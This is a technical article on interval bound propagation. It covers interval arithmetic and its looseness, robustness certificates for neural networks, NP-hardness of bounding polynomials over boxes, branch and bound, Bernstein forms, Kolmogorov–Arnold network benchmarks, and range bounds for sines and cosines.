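# Interval bound propagation: bounding functions over input boxes and certifying Gaussian processes and neural networks

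## Boxes, intervals and what a certificate states

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the output of a function when each input may lie anywhere in some interval. The set of possible inputs is a box, in which each coordinate varies independently over its own interval. If the vector x^L collects the lower ends of these intervals and x^U the upper ends, the box is T = [x^L, x^U]. In one dimension, a box is an ordinary interval, and in two, it is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. For a greyscale image, it has one dimension per pixel.

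The values that f takes on the box T form its range, whose ends are the true minimum and maximum of f on T. Finding those ends can take a great deal of computation. A sound bound is one that no input in the box violates, though it may be loose. If the true maximum is 0.25, then 0.25, 1 and 1,000 are all sound upper bounds, but 1,000 is probably too loose to be useful. IBP always produces sound bounds, and does so with little computation. How loose they are depends on the function, the size of the box and, less obviously, the way the function is written.

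### The interval rules

IBP splits f into elementary operations and replaces each one with an operation on intervals. For inputs x in [a, b] and y in [c, d] the replacements are these:

| Operation | Resulting interval |
|---|---|
| x + y | [a + c, b + d] |
| x − y | [a − d, b − c] |
| x · y | [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)] |
| x² | [a², b²] if a ≥ 0; [b², a²] if b ≤ 0; [0, max(a², b²)] if a < 0 < b |
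| g(x), g increasing | [g(a), g(b)] |
| g(x), g decreasing | [g(b), g(a)] |

Each rule returns the exact range of its own operation. A difference is smallest when the first number is as small as possible and the second is as large as possible, so its lower bound is a − d. For fixed y, the product xy is linear in x, so its extremes occur at x = a or x = b. The same is true of y for fixed x, which leaves four corners to check. The square has three cases because x² falls until x reaches 0 and rises afterwards. Moore (1968), in *Practical aspects of interval computation*, derives the arithmetic rules from elementary facts about inequalities, for instance that a ≤ x ≤ b and c ≤ y ≤ d give a + c ≤ x + y ≤ b + d.

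An interval extension of a function is a version of it that takes intervals and returns an interval containing every possible output. Interval extensions compose, and the reason takes only a few lines. Suppose f(x) = h(g(x)), and let G and H be interval extensions of g and h. Take any x in T. Then g(x) lies in G(T), because G is sound. Since g(x) is a point of the interval G(T), the value h(g(x)) lies in H(G(T)), because H is sound. So H(G(T)) contains f(x) for every x in T. A third operation adds one more step of the same kind, and so does a hundredth. Alefeld and Mayer (2000), in *Interval analysis*, call this inclusion the fundamental property behind nearly all applications of interval arithmetic, and they stress how little it requires: the two ends of the input interval are enough to bound the function over everything in between. (A computer must also round lower ends down and upper ends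 up, or rounding error can spoil the guarantee.)

The scheme suits neural networks because each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants and applies a simple function to every coordinate. That function is very often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. ReLU never decreases, so its rule is to apply it to both ends of the interval. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) builds the interval version of a ReLU network this way, operation by operation, and that version is sound by the argument above.

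Interval bounds on operations with two arguments stay sound even when both arguments depend on the same x, though they may no longer be tight. For example, if u lies in U and v lies in V, then u − v lies in U − V whether or not u and v are related.

### One polynomial, three bounds

The function f(x) = x − x² is 0 at both ends of [0, 1] and reaches its maximum of 1/4 at x = 1/2, so its range on this interval is [0, 1/4]. Several algebraic expressions equal f(x) for every real x, but the interval rules give a different bound for each.

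| Form | Steps on [0, 1] | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| x − x² | [0, 1] − [0, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| x(1 − x) | [0, 1] · [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 1/4 − (x − 1/2)² | 1/4 − [−1/2, 1/2]² = 1/4 − [0, 1/4] | [0, 1/4] |

*Interval dependency*, in the documentation of the Python package pyuncertainnumber, evaluates these three forms and gets the same intervals. All three bounds are sound, but the first is eight times as wide as the range and the second is four times as wide.

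In the first form, x − x², reaching −1 would require x = 0 in the first term and x = 1 in the second, which no single x satisfies. The subtraction rule takes only the two intervals as input, so it cannot account for both coming from the same variable. The rules therefore compute the exact range of x − y² with x and y varying independently over [0, 1]. The looseness that results from treating repeated occurrences of a variable as independent is called the dependency problem. Kearfott's *Interval Arithmetic* (2016) gives an example where it is larger. On [−2, 2], (x + 1)(x − 1) has the range [−1, 3], but the rules return [−9, 3]. The −9 is the product of x + 1 = 3, which requires x = 2, and x − 1 = −3, which requires x = −2.

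Even the third form depends on how the program computes the square. If it uses the product (x − 1/2)(x − 1/2), the multiplication rule takes two copies of [−1/2, 1/2] and returns [−1/4, 1/4], so the final bound is [0, 1/2], twice as wide as it should be. The separate rule for squares prevents this.

Moore proved that if each variable occurs only once in the expression for a continuous function, the interval rules return the function's exact range on every box where they apply. Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Sriboonchitta point out in *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact* that completing the square puts any quadratic in one variable into this form, given an interval rule for squares. Loose bounds on such quadratics can therefore be made exact by rewriting the expression.

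Some expressions cannot be rewritten so that the interval rules give their exact range on every box. Kosheleva and colleagues give the example x₁³ − x₁x₂. For a fixed x₂ between 1 and 3 and x₁ in [0, 1], the derivative 3x₁² − x₂ is zero at x₁ = √(x₂/3), where the polynomial reaches its minimum, −(2/3)·x₂√x₂/√3. The interval rules for arithmetic, powers, minima and maxima only add, subtract, multiply, divide and choose among cases, and no sequence of these steps produces the square root of x₂. The range is still easy to find using the derivative. Kosheleva and colleagues describe which expressions have an exact form, and how to find it, as an open question.

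Interval bounds get tighter as the box shrinks. On [1/2 − r, 1/2 + r] the true range of x − x² is [1/4 − r², 1/4], and applying the interval rules to the expression as written gives [1/4 − 2r − r², 1/4 + 2r − r²]. The error at each end shrinks roughly in proportion to r, in line with a general theorem of Moore's, which is why splitting a box into pieces sharpens the result. But the width of the true range is r², which shrinks faster, so the bound gets worse relative to the range even as its absolute error falls. At r = 0.1 the rules give [0.04, 0.44], which is forty times wider than the true range of [0.24, 0.25].

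Readers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a wide bound must be loose. Moore works through the recurrence Iₙ = 1 − n·Iₙ₋₁, which starts from I₀ = 1 − 1/e, about 0.632. Knowing I₀ only to two decimals, he begins with [0.63, 0.64], and by I₇ the interval has grown to [−39.6, 10.8], although the correct value is about 0.112. Each step uses the unknown once, so there is no dependency problem, and the interval is exactly the set of values I₇ could take if I₀ were anywhere in [0.63, 0.64]. It is wide because the recurrence multiplies the initial uncertainty of 0.01 by 7! = 5,040.

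### Rotating a square

With several outputs, a second kind of looseness can arise even when the interval for each output is exact. Take the square in which x and y each range over [−1, 1] and rotate it by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are u = (x − y)/√2 and v = (x + y)/√2. Each formula uses x and y once, so the rules give the exact range, [−√2, √2], for both u and v. But the rotated square is a diamond, and the box [−√2, √2] × [−√2, √2] around it has four empty corners. The corner u = v = √2, for example, would need x = 2, which is outside the original square.

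This is the wrapping effect, the looseness that arises when each step encloses a rotated or sheared set in a new axis-aligned box. Rump and Kashiwagi, in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, use the same square as the simplest example: the best enclosing box has sides √2 times as long. Its area is therefore twice that of the square. (An older survey, Kearfott's *Interval Computations*, has √2 for the area, which is the factor for the side.)

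One rotation adds little excess to the bounds, but the next step starts from the whole box, including its empty corners. After a rotation back by 45 degrees, the true set is the original square, while the interval calculation returns [−2, 2] in each coordinate. Eight 45-degree rotations in the same direction make a full turn and leave the box with sides 16 times too long. Kearfott describes this exponential growth in the step-by-step solution of differential equations, where it has been a persistent obstacle. Deep networks have the same structure, because every layer mixes its coordinates through a weight matrix and IBP puts a new box around the result before the next layer.

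### From bounds to a robustness certificate

The interest in networks comes from adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. To prove that no such change exists, one must first define which changes count as small. The most common choice allows every coordinate to move by at most ε, the perturbation radius. The allowed inputs then form a ball in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change by its largest coordinate. For an image x₀ with brightness scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, each pixel can independently become lighter or darker by up to 0.1.

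That ball is itself a box, T = [x₀ − ε, x₀ + ε], so IBP can start from it with no loss. A Euclidean ball would first have to be enclosed in a larger box. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, the box around a Euclidean ball of radius ε has corners 28ε from the centre.

A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. IBP carries T through the network and ends with an interval for every score. Write t for the correct class. The network is provably right on all of T if

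lower bound of score t > upper bound of score y, for every other class y.

For every input in T, the score of t is at least its lower bound, and every other class's score is at most its upper bound. So if the lower bound of t exceeds the upper bound of every other class, t has the highest score throughout T. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) express the same condition as a subtraction in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. The upper bound of another class y minus the lower bound of t limits how far any perturbation can raise the score of y above that of t. If the difference is negative, y scores below t for every input in T.

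When the condition holds, the computation is a robustness certificate. It covers infinitely many inputs, but only around one image, at one radius and for one fixed set of weights. Another image needs its own certificate, and so does the same image at a larger ε. The certificate may not cover a rotation of even a few degrees, which can change many pixels by far more than ε.

### When the certificate fails

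If the intervals overlap and the condition does not hold, the failed test does not show whether the box contains a bad input or the bounds are just too loose. For example, suppose two classes have scores A = x + 1 and B = x, with x in [0, 2]. The intervals are [1, 3] for A and [0, 2] for B. They overlap, so there is no certificate, although A exceeds B by exactly 1 at every point. This is the dependency problem again, since both scores rise and fall with the same x. Simplifying A − B to the constant 1 before applying any interval rule would have proved that A is always larger.

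Mirman and colleagues draw a small network with the same defect. It takes one number as input, and the sign of its output is the label. The network is robust on each of the input intervals [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3], but interval propagation returns [−1, 1] for all three, which leaves the sign undecided. They add that this is usual with ordinary training, where verifiers that rely on approximation can certify only a small percentage of the images that are safe from attack.

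An attack instead searches the box for an input that the network gets wrong. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the network's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the box. If the search succeeds, anyone can confirm the error by running the network on the input it found. A failed search is only weak evidence that no such input exists. Gowal and colleagues give an example with a small network and an image of a handwritten eight at ε = 0.1. After 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, the network still classified the worst image PGD had found as an "eight". Exhaustive search of the same box then found an image that the network classified as a "two".

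The polynomial x − x² shows the same asymmetry. Its largest value at the points 0, 0.3 and 1 is 0.21, which is below its true maximum of 0.25 at x = 1/2. The true maximum always lies between the largest sampled value and any sound upper bound. Similarly, the share of test images on which a network is truly robust is at least the certified accuracy, which is the share of images with a certificate, and at most the accuracy under attack. If these two figures are close, they give a good estimate of the true share. If they are far apart, one cannot tell whether the attack was weak or the bounds were loose.

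Given enough time, complete verifiers decide each case exactly. In the worst case they must enumerate an enormous number of possibilities, which makes them impractical for large networks.

### Where the idea came from

Two-sided bounds go back to Archimedes, who bounded π using polygons inside and outside a circle. Interval arithmetic was developed several times in the twentieth century. Kearfott lists apparently independent versions by Rosalind Young in 1931, Paul Dwyer in 1951 and Mieczysław Warmus in 1956. Sunaga's *Theory of an interval algebra and its application to numerical analysis* (1958) went further, and Alefeld and Mayer consider it probably the most important paper for the development of the subject. It contains the rules of interval arithmetic, boxes in several dimensions and the principle of bounding a function from the endpoints of its input intervals. Few people noticed this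 work until Ramon Moore published the first book on interval analysis in 1966.

It is hard to establish whether Moore knew of Sunaga's work early on. Anguelov and Markov (*60th Anniversary of the Seminal Paper on Interval Analysis and Computations*, 2018) report that Sunaga's paper soon reached Moore and his doctoral supervisor, George Forsythe, but they cite only a private communication. Eldon Hansen and Bill Walster (obituary, *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)*, 2016) date Moore's idea to 1958, the year Sunaga's paper appeared.

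Specialists later grew wary of the plain method. Kosheleva and colleagues write that applying the rules directly usually gives bounds far too wide for serious problems, and that the method is now used mainly as a component of better algorithms. Machine learning still adopted the plain method, partly because the alternatives were disappointing. Stronger attacks kept breaking defences designed against particular attacks, and exact verification was too slow for networks of useful size. IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so it is practical to repeat at every training step.

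The other reason is that someone training a network can choose its weights with the bounds in mind, whereas a numerical analyst usually has to take the function as given. Gowal and colleagues included the interval bound in the training loss and found that the bounds, which are loose on networks in general, became tight on the networks trained this way.

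## Polynomials over a box

For several families of polynomials, the minimum and maximum over a box always occur at points on a short list known in advance. Evaluating the polynomial at those points gives its exact range without the interval rules. A minimum or maximum found this way is called a closed-form extremum. For other polynomials, the exact range soon becomes impractical to compute, and one has to choose among sound bounds that differ in tightness and in the computation they require.

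### One variable at a time

A parabola ax² + bx + c turns once, at its vertex x = −b/(2a), so its minimum and maximum on an interval each lie at an endpoint or, if the vertex is inside the interval, at the vertex. For example, 2x² − 3x + 1 on [0, 2] equals 1 and 3 at the endpoints and −1/8 at the vertex x = 3/4, so its range is [−1/8, 3]. The interval rules, applied to the expression as written, give the wider interval [−5, 9]. On [1, 2] the vertex is outside the interval, so the endpoints alone determine the range, which is [0, 3].

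The same method works for a sum p₁(x₁) + … + p_d(x_d) in which each term has its own variable. The coordinates of a box vary independently, so the minimum of the sum is the sum of the minima. Minimizing a sum of 784 parabolas, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, takes at most 3 × 784 = 2,352 evaluations. The squared distance from a fixed point, which appears in Gaussian process kernels, is also a sum of parabolas. The method fails if the sum includes even one product such as x₁x₂, because the value of x₁ that minimizes the sum then depends on x₂.

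A polynomial of higher degree in one variable reaches its minimum and maximum over an interval at the ends or at points inside where the derivative is zero. For x³ − x on [0, 1], the derivative 3x² − 1 is zero only at x = 1/√3, about 0.577. The polynomial is about −0.385 there and 0 at both ends, so its range is about [−0.385, 0].

Formulas for the roots of a polynomial in terms of arithmetic and radicals exist up to degree four, and the Abel–Ruffini theorem rules out a general one for degree five. Since the derivative has one degree less than the polynomial, general formulas for the critical points exist only for polynomials up to degree five. For higher degrees, software finds the derivative's roots numerically. Near a minimum, the polynomial's value at an approximate root is slightly too high to be a sound lower bound. Enclosing the root in a very short interval and applying the interval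 rules there restores soundness and loosens the bound very little.

### Corners

A multilinear polynomial, in which no variable appears squared or to any higher power, reaches its maximum and minimum over a box at corners. As with the product xy, fixing all variables but one leaves a straight line, which is highest at one end of its interval. From any point in the box, one can therefore move each coordinate in turn to an end of its interval without lowering the value, and finish at a corner. The same argument applies to the minimum. For example, if two independent events have probabilities x and y, the probability that exactly one happens is x + y − 2xy. Its values at the corners of the unit square are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so its range is [0, 1], while the interval rules give [−2, 2].

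A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, so checking them all becomes infeasible as d grows. Ten variables give only 1,024 corners, but 784 pixels give more than 10^236.

The argument can still apply when a polynomial contains squares. *Treewidth and the complexity of box-constrained quadratic programs* (Del Pia and Khajavirad, 2026) uses the fact that a quadratic over a box has a minimum at which every variable whose square has a zero or negative coefficient is at an end of its interval. With the other variables fixed, the quadratic is a straight line or a downward-opening parabola in that variable, so an end of the interval always attains the minimum. For a maximum, the same holds for variables whose squares have a zero or positive coefficient.

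A convex quadratic, one that never curves downwards in any direction, meets that second condition in every variable, so it has a maximum at a corner. Its minimum can lie anywhere in the box, but every local minimum of a convex function is also global, so a descent method cannot get stuck at a wrong answer. Algorithms find the minimum in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. Černý, Hladík and Kreinovich note in *Complexity of computation of the range of a quadratic form* that finding the minimum is easy in this case and finding the maximum is NP-hard.

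### Why there is no general formula

*Some NP-Complete Problems in Quadratic and Nonlinear Programming* (Murty and Kabadi, 1987) proves in a few lines that minimising a quadratic over a box is NP-hard. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve, in polynomial time, every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

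They start from the subset sum problem: given positive integers d₁, …, d_n and a target d₀, do some of the integers add up exactly to the target? This is one of the classic hard problems. They then give each integer a variable y_j in [0, 1] and minimise

(d₁y₁ + … + d_ny_n − d₀)² + y₁(1 − y₁) + … + y_n(1 − y_n).

No term can be negative on the box. The terms y_j(1 − y_j) are all 0 only if every y_j is 0 or 1, so that the point selects a subset of the integers. The square is then 0 only if that subset adds up to the target. So the minimum is 0 if a solution exists and positive otherwise. With the integers 3, 5 and 9 and the target 12, the point (1, 0, 1) gives 0. With the target 10, no subset works, so the minimum is positive. An algorithm that could always compute the minimum quickly could also solve every subset sum problem quickly.

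Even multilinear quadratics are hard to maximize over a box. Given a network with a variable in [0, 1] for each point, the sum of x_i + x_j − 2x_ix_j over all links is one example. At a corner of the box, the zeros and ones divide the points into two groups, and the sum counts the links between them. Because the sum is multilinear, it reaches its maximum at a corner, so its maximum is the largest number of links that any division can cut. Finding that number is the maximum cut problem, another standard NP-hard problem.

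In practice this rules out a method that is exact and fast on every quadratic, but some quadratics can still be solved exactly in reasonable time. With a few variables, one can solve a small system of linear equations on each of the box's 3^d faces, where each coordinate is at its lower end, at its upper end or in between. With many variables, special structure can help. For example, *A new polynomially solvable class of quadratic optimization problems with box constraints* (2019) gives an algorithm that takes polynomial time for any fixed rank, which is the number of independent directions in which the quadratic part varies. Being nearly convex does not help in the same way, because the problem is already NP-hard for quadratics that curve downward in only one direction.

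Which variables multiply each other also matters. These products can be represented by a graph with a point for each variable and an edge between two variables whose product appears. If the graph has no cycles, Del Pia and Khajavirad find the exact minimum in a number of operations that grows with the square of the number of variables. They start with a variable that has only one neighbour and compute the lowest contribution it can make as a function of the neighbour's value. That function consists of pieces of parabolas, few enough to store exactly. They add this function to the neighbour's own terms, drop the first variable and repeat until one variable is left.

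Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and trees have treewidth one. The problem is already NP-hard at treewidth two, even with whole-number coefficients no larger than 5. The same quadratics would be easy to optimize if the variables could only be 0 or 1. The difficulty comes from variables whose squared term has a positive coefficient, because their best value can lie strictly between the ends of their interval.

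Kreinovich and Kosheleva, in *Approximate Version of Interval Computation Is Still NP-Hard*, show that for polynomials of arbitrary degree, computing a bound at most twice as wide as the range is also NP-hard, as it is for any other constant factor. They raise a hard quadratic to a high power. Suppose one needs to know whether the largest cut in a network has 100 links or 99. The maxima of the cut polynomial differ by only 1%, but those of its 70th power differ by a factor of slightly more than two, so a bound at most twice too wide would distinguish the two cases. They leave open whether the result also holds for quadratics. They credit the original proof that computing polynomial ranges is NP-hard to A. A. Gaganov's 1981 thesis at Leningrad University.

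If a polynomial is convex on the box, its minimum is easy to compute, but convexity is hard to detect above degree two. A quadratic has constant second derivatives, so testing it for convexity requires checking only one matrix. A cubic's second derivatives vary across the box, and *On the Complexity of Detecting Convexity over a Box* (2018) proves that testing whether a cubic is convex on a box is NP-hard. Optimisation software therefore mostly limits the test to quadratics and other functions with special structure.

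### Splitting the box

We can work out by hand that the quadratic x² − xy + y² has range [0, 4] on [−1, 2] × [0, 1]. It equals (x − y/2)² + ¾y², which is never negative and is 0 at the origin, so its minimum is 0. It is also convex, so its maximum is the largest of the corner values 1, 3, 4 and 3.

The interval rules put x² in [0, 4], xy in [−1, 2] and y² in [0, 1], which gives [−2, 6], twice the true width. Part of the excess comes from the dependency problem, since the lower bound of −2 would require x = 0 in x² and x = 2 in xy. Completing the square tightens the result to [0, 4.75]. This would give the exact range for a quadratic in one variable, but here the result is still too wide because y occurs twice.

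Splitting the box, here at x = 0, tightens the bounds without any algebra. On the left part, [−1, 0] × [0, 1], the interval rules give [0, 3], which happens to be exact. On the right part, [0, 2] × [0, 1], they give [−2, 5]. The two parts cover the original box, so the range lies within the union of these intervals, [−2, 5].

Branch and bound repeats this step, but only on boxes that could still affect the result. When searching for the maximum, it keeps the highest function value found so far and discards every box whose upper bound does not exceed it. Here, the corner (2, 0) gives the value 4, and the search could run as follows.

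| Box | Interval bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 2] × [0, 1] | [−2, 6] | split at x = 0 |
| [−1, 0] × [0, 1] | [0, 3] | discard |
| [0, 2] × [0, 1] | [−2, 5] | split at x = 1 |
| [0, 1] × [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | discard |
| [1, 2] × [0, 1] | [−1, 5] | split at y = 1/2 |
| [1, 2] × [0, 1/2] | [0, 4.25] | keep |
| [1, 2] × [1/2, 1] | [−0.75, 4.5] | keep |

After three splits, we know that the maximum lies between 4 and 4.5, which may be precise enough. Proving that the function never exceeds 5, for example, takes only the first split.

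Interval bounds on the derivative can yield the exact maximum sooner. On [1, 2] × [0, 1], the derivative with respect to x is 2x − y, which lies in [1, 4] by the interval rules. The function therefore increases with x throughout that box, so its maximum lies on the edge x = 2. On that edge it equals y² − 2y + 4, whose largest value on [0, 1] is 4, at y = 0. The function does not exceed 4 on any other box, so its overall maximum is exactly 4.

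The method still converges without such shortcuts, because interval bounds tighten as the boxes shrink and the highest upper bound comes down towards the true maximum. The search stops when the gap between that bound and the best value found is small enough. Stopping earlier gives a looser bound that is still sound.

The number of boxes limits the method. Cutting each side into ten pieces makes 100 boxes in two dimensions and ten billion in ten dimensions. Discarding boxes early can save most of this work, but not always, because many boxes near a maximum contain values almost as high as the best one. The search can't drop these boxes until their bounds are very tight. Better rules for choosing which box to split, and where, help on many problems, but no known rule avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

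### The Bernstein form

A different way to tighten the bound is to write the polynomial in terms of other building blocks. On [0, 1], the Bernstein polynomials of degree n are

B_i(x) = C(n, i) · xⁱ · (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i = 0, …, n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. None of them is negative on [0, 1], and at every x they add up to 1, because their sum is the expansion of (x + (1 − x))ⁿ. If p(x) = b₀B₀(x) + … + b_nB_n(x), then p(x) is a weighted average of the coefficients b_i, with weights that depend on x. An average cannot fall outside the numbers that go into it, so the smallest and largest coefficients are sound bounds on p over [0, 1].

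Every polynomial of degree n has such a form. If p(x) = a₀ + a₁x + … + a_nxⁿ, then b_i is the sum of a_j · C(i, j)/C(n, j) over j from 0 to i. For x³ − x, where a₁ = −1 and a₃ = 1, this gives

b₀ = 0, b₁ = −1/3, b₂ = −2/3, b₃ = −1 + 1 = 0.

So x³ − x lies in [−2/3, 0] on [0, 1]. The first and last coefficients always equal the polynomial's values at 0 and 1. If the largest coefficient is one of these two, the polynomial attains it and the upper bound is exact. The same holds for the smallest coefficient and the lower bound. Here, the first and last coefficients are both 0, the largest value, so the upper bound is exact. The lower bound comes from b₂, a middle coefficient, and is well below the true minimum of −0.385.

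*Safe, Optimal, Real-time Trajectory Planning with a Parallel Constrained Bernstein Algorithm* (2020) describes two ways to tighten the bound. The first treats the cubic as a polynomial of degree four whose leading coefficient is zero, which gives Bernstein coefficients of 0, −1/4, −1/2, −1/2 and 0. The second splits the interval in half, which takes only a few averages. Averaging neighbouring coefficients of 0, −1/3, −2/3 and 0 gives −1/6, −1/2 and −1/3. Averaging those gives −1/3 and −5/12, and a last average gives −3/8. The first number in each row gives the coefficients on [0, 1/2], which are 0, −1/6, −1/3 and −3/8. The last number in each row, read from the bottom row up, gives those on [1/2, 1], which are −3/8, −5/12, −1/3 and 0.

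| Method for x³ − x on [0, 1] | Bound |
|---|---|
| Interval rules on x³ − x | [−1, 1] |
| Interval rules on x(x² − 1) | [−1, 0] |
| Bernstein form, degree 3 | [−0.667, 0] |
| Bernstein form, degree 4 | [−0.5, 0] |
| Bernstein form, degree 3, split at x = 1/2 | [−0.417, 0] |
| Exact range | [−0.385, 0] |

One split reduces the error in the lower bound from 0.282 to 0.032. With the same split, the interval rules on x³ − x still give [−0.875, 0.5]. The trajectory planner uses splitting, so in effect it runs branch and bound with Bernstein coefficients instead of interval rules.

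For other intervals, *Linear Optimization of Polynomials and Rational Functions over Boxes* (2019) first rescales each variable to run from 0 to 1 and then computes the coefficients of the rescaled polynomial. With several variables, the building blocks are products of one-variable Bernstein polynomials. *Certified Roundoff Error Bounds using Bernstein Expansions and Sparse Krivine-Stengle Representations* (2018), which applies the method to rounding errors in computer programs, gives the number of coefficients as the product of (k_i + 1) over the variables, where k_i is the degree in variable i. A polynomial of degree three in each of ten variables therefore has 4¹⁰ coefficients, a little over a million.

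*PolyARBerNN* (2022), which describes a solver for polynomial inequalities, claims that if no variable changes sign within the box, the time needed to find the smallest and largest Bernstein coefficients does not depend on the number of variables. That cannot be true of every polynomial unless NP-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time. The Bernstein coefficients of a multilinear polynomial on the unit box are its values at the corners, so finding the largest one would solve the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. A shortcut of this kind has to rely on some regularity in the coefficients that not every polynomial has.

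### Splines in a neural network

Some neural networks use polynomials where most use ReLU. If a layer applies a polynomial to each coordinate separately, evaluating it at the ends of that coordinate's interval and at the roots of its derivative inside the interval gives the exact output box. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), a recent design of this type, learn a separate function φ for each connection. This function is usually a spline, a curve built from polynomial pieces that meet at points called knots. Each unit outputs the sum φ₁(x₁) + … + φ_n(x_n).

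In *KAN-Robust-Bench*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026) propagate intervals through these networks by finding the minimum and maximum of each spline over its input interval, then summing the minima and maxima separately. Each term in the sum depends on a different variable, so the result is the exact range of each unit if the spline extremes are exact. The dependency problem returns at the next layer because the outputs of different units share the same inputs.

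They do not specify how to compute the spline's extremes, and the guarantee depends on the method used. For a cubic spline, it is enough to check the ends of the interval, the knots inside it and the roots of the derivative, of which each piece has at most two. Evaluating the spline on a grid instead could miss the true extremes, which would make the bounds unsound.

They trained three KAN image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For interval training, they mixed the ordinary loss with one computed from the interval bounds, raising the weight of the interval loss to one half and the radius ε to 4/255. For comparison, they also trained the networks in the ordinary way and adversarially (partly on images altered by an attack). The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly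 under an attack of 50 steps of projected gradient descent with ε = 8/255.

| Network and data | Ordinary training | Interval training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAN-Mixers, CIFAR-10 | 7.60 | 9.05 | 41.38 |
| KANICE, CIFAR-10 | 6.31 | 11.81 | 37.99 |
| PoolKANNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 2.36 | 16.29 | 54.61 |
| KAN-Mixers, SVHN | 24.89 | 32.96 | 68.90 |
| KANICE, SVHN | 37.88 | 31.20 | 51.00 |
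| PoolKANNeXt, SVHN | 11.86 | 29.18 | 63.03 |

Interval training helped in five of the six cases, mostly by a modest amount, and made KANICE worse on SVHN. Adversarial training did much better in every case, but the comparison favours it because it used the same perturbation radius as the attack, while interval training used half that radius.

The benchmark also omits certified accuracy under interval bounds, which is what those bounds are meant to provide. Meymani and Razavi-Far give the formula for it but report certified accuracy only for randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The guarantee from randomized smoothing covers a Euclidean ball and holds only with high probability. The accuracies under attack in the table give only an upper limit on how many images the interval bounds could certify at ε = 8/255.

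## Sines and cosines over a box

Finding the exact range of a polynomial on an interval usually means solving for the points where its derivative is zero. Sine and cosine need no such step, because their turning points sit at fixed, evenly spaced positions. For every whole number k, sin x peaks at 1 when x = π/2 + 2πk and falls to its lowest value, −1, when x = −π/2 + 2πk. In between, it only rises or only falls. The exact range on [a, b] therefore takes three steps:

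1. Compute sin a and sin b. The smaller is the provisional minimum and the larger the provisional maximum.
2. If [a, b] contains a peak, change the maximum to 1.
3. If [a, b] contains a trough, change the minimum to −1.

On [1, 3], sine is 0.841 at the left endpoint and 0.141 at the right. The peak at π/2, about 1.571, lies inside the interval, and the nearest troughs, at −1.571 and 4.712, lie outside it, so the range is [0.141, 1]. Checking only the endpoints would give [0.141, 0.841], which is unsound because it omits the values above 0.841.

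To check whether sine has a peak in [a, b], a program computes (a − π/2)/2π and (b − π/2)/2π and looks for a whole number between them. For [1, 3] these are −0.09 and 0.23, and 0 lies between them, so there is a peak. If rounding leaves doubt about a peak very close to one end, the program can count it as inside, which loosens the bound only slightly. Cosine works the same way, with peaks at 2πk and troughs at π + 2πk.

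The method extends to cos(w·x) on a box, where w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d for fixed weights w. Each variable occurs once in w·x, so the interval rules give its exact range, and the range of cosine over that interval is the exact range of cos(w·x). For example, 2x − y has the range [−1, 2] on the unit square. Cosine peaks at 0, inside this interval, and equals 0.540 and −0.416 at the ends, so cos(2x − y) has the range [−0.416, 1]. Such cosines also occur in the spectral kernels of Gaussian processes, for which *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) derives analytical bounds.

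The range of sin²x follows from the range of sin x and the rule for squares. On [−1/2, 1/2], sin x lies in [−0.479, 0.479], so sin²x has the range [0, 0.230]. The identity sin²x = (1 − cos 2x)/2 gives the same range, because x occurs only once on the right-hand side.

### Merging waves of the same frequency

On [0, π/2], sin x and cos x both range over [0, 1], so adding their intervals gives [0, 2] for sin x + cos x. The dependency problem makes this too wide, but two waves of the same frequency always add up to a single wave:

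A sin ωx + B cos ωx = R sin(ωx + φ), with R = √(A² + B²).

Expanding the right-hand side gives R cos φ · sin ωx + R sin φ · cos ωx, so φ is the angle for which R cos φ = A and R sin φ = B. With A = B = 1 and ω = 1, the sum is √2 sin(x + π/4). As x runs over [0, π/2], the argument runs over [π/4, 3π/4]. The sine is 0.707 at both ends of this interval and peaks at 1 inside it, so the exact range of the sum is [1, 1.414]. Bounding the terms separately gave an interval almost five times as wide.

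We can merge longer sums too, by expanding every shifted wave into a sine and a cosine, adding up the coefficients of each, and merging the two remaining terms. This also works on a box if all the waves share the same w·x.

### Different frequencies and polynomial factors

Waves of different frequencies do not combine into a single wave, but an identity sometimes helps bound their sum. Since cos 2x = 1 − 2 sin²x, the sum sin x + cos 2x equals 1 + s − 2s², where s = sin x. On [0, π/2], s covers [0, 1], so the sum has the range [0, 1.125]. Bounding the two terms separately gives [−1, 2]. For whole-number frequencies, the substitution t = tan(x/2) makes the turning points roots of a polynomial whose degree is twice the highest frequency. At frequency three the degree is six, and no general formula exists for the roots. A sum such as sin x + sin(√2 x) does not reduce to a polynomial.

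Computing the exact range of a sum of cosines in many variables is NP-hard, even though the range of each cosine alone is easy to compute. The average of cos(x_i + x_j) and cos(x_i − x_j) is cos x_i cos x_j. If every x_i ranges over [0, π], the values u_i = cos x_i range independently over [−1, 1]. Summing (1 − u_iu_j)/2 over the links of a network then gives the maximum cut polynomial again, with each variable rescaled from [0, 1] to [−1, 1].

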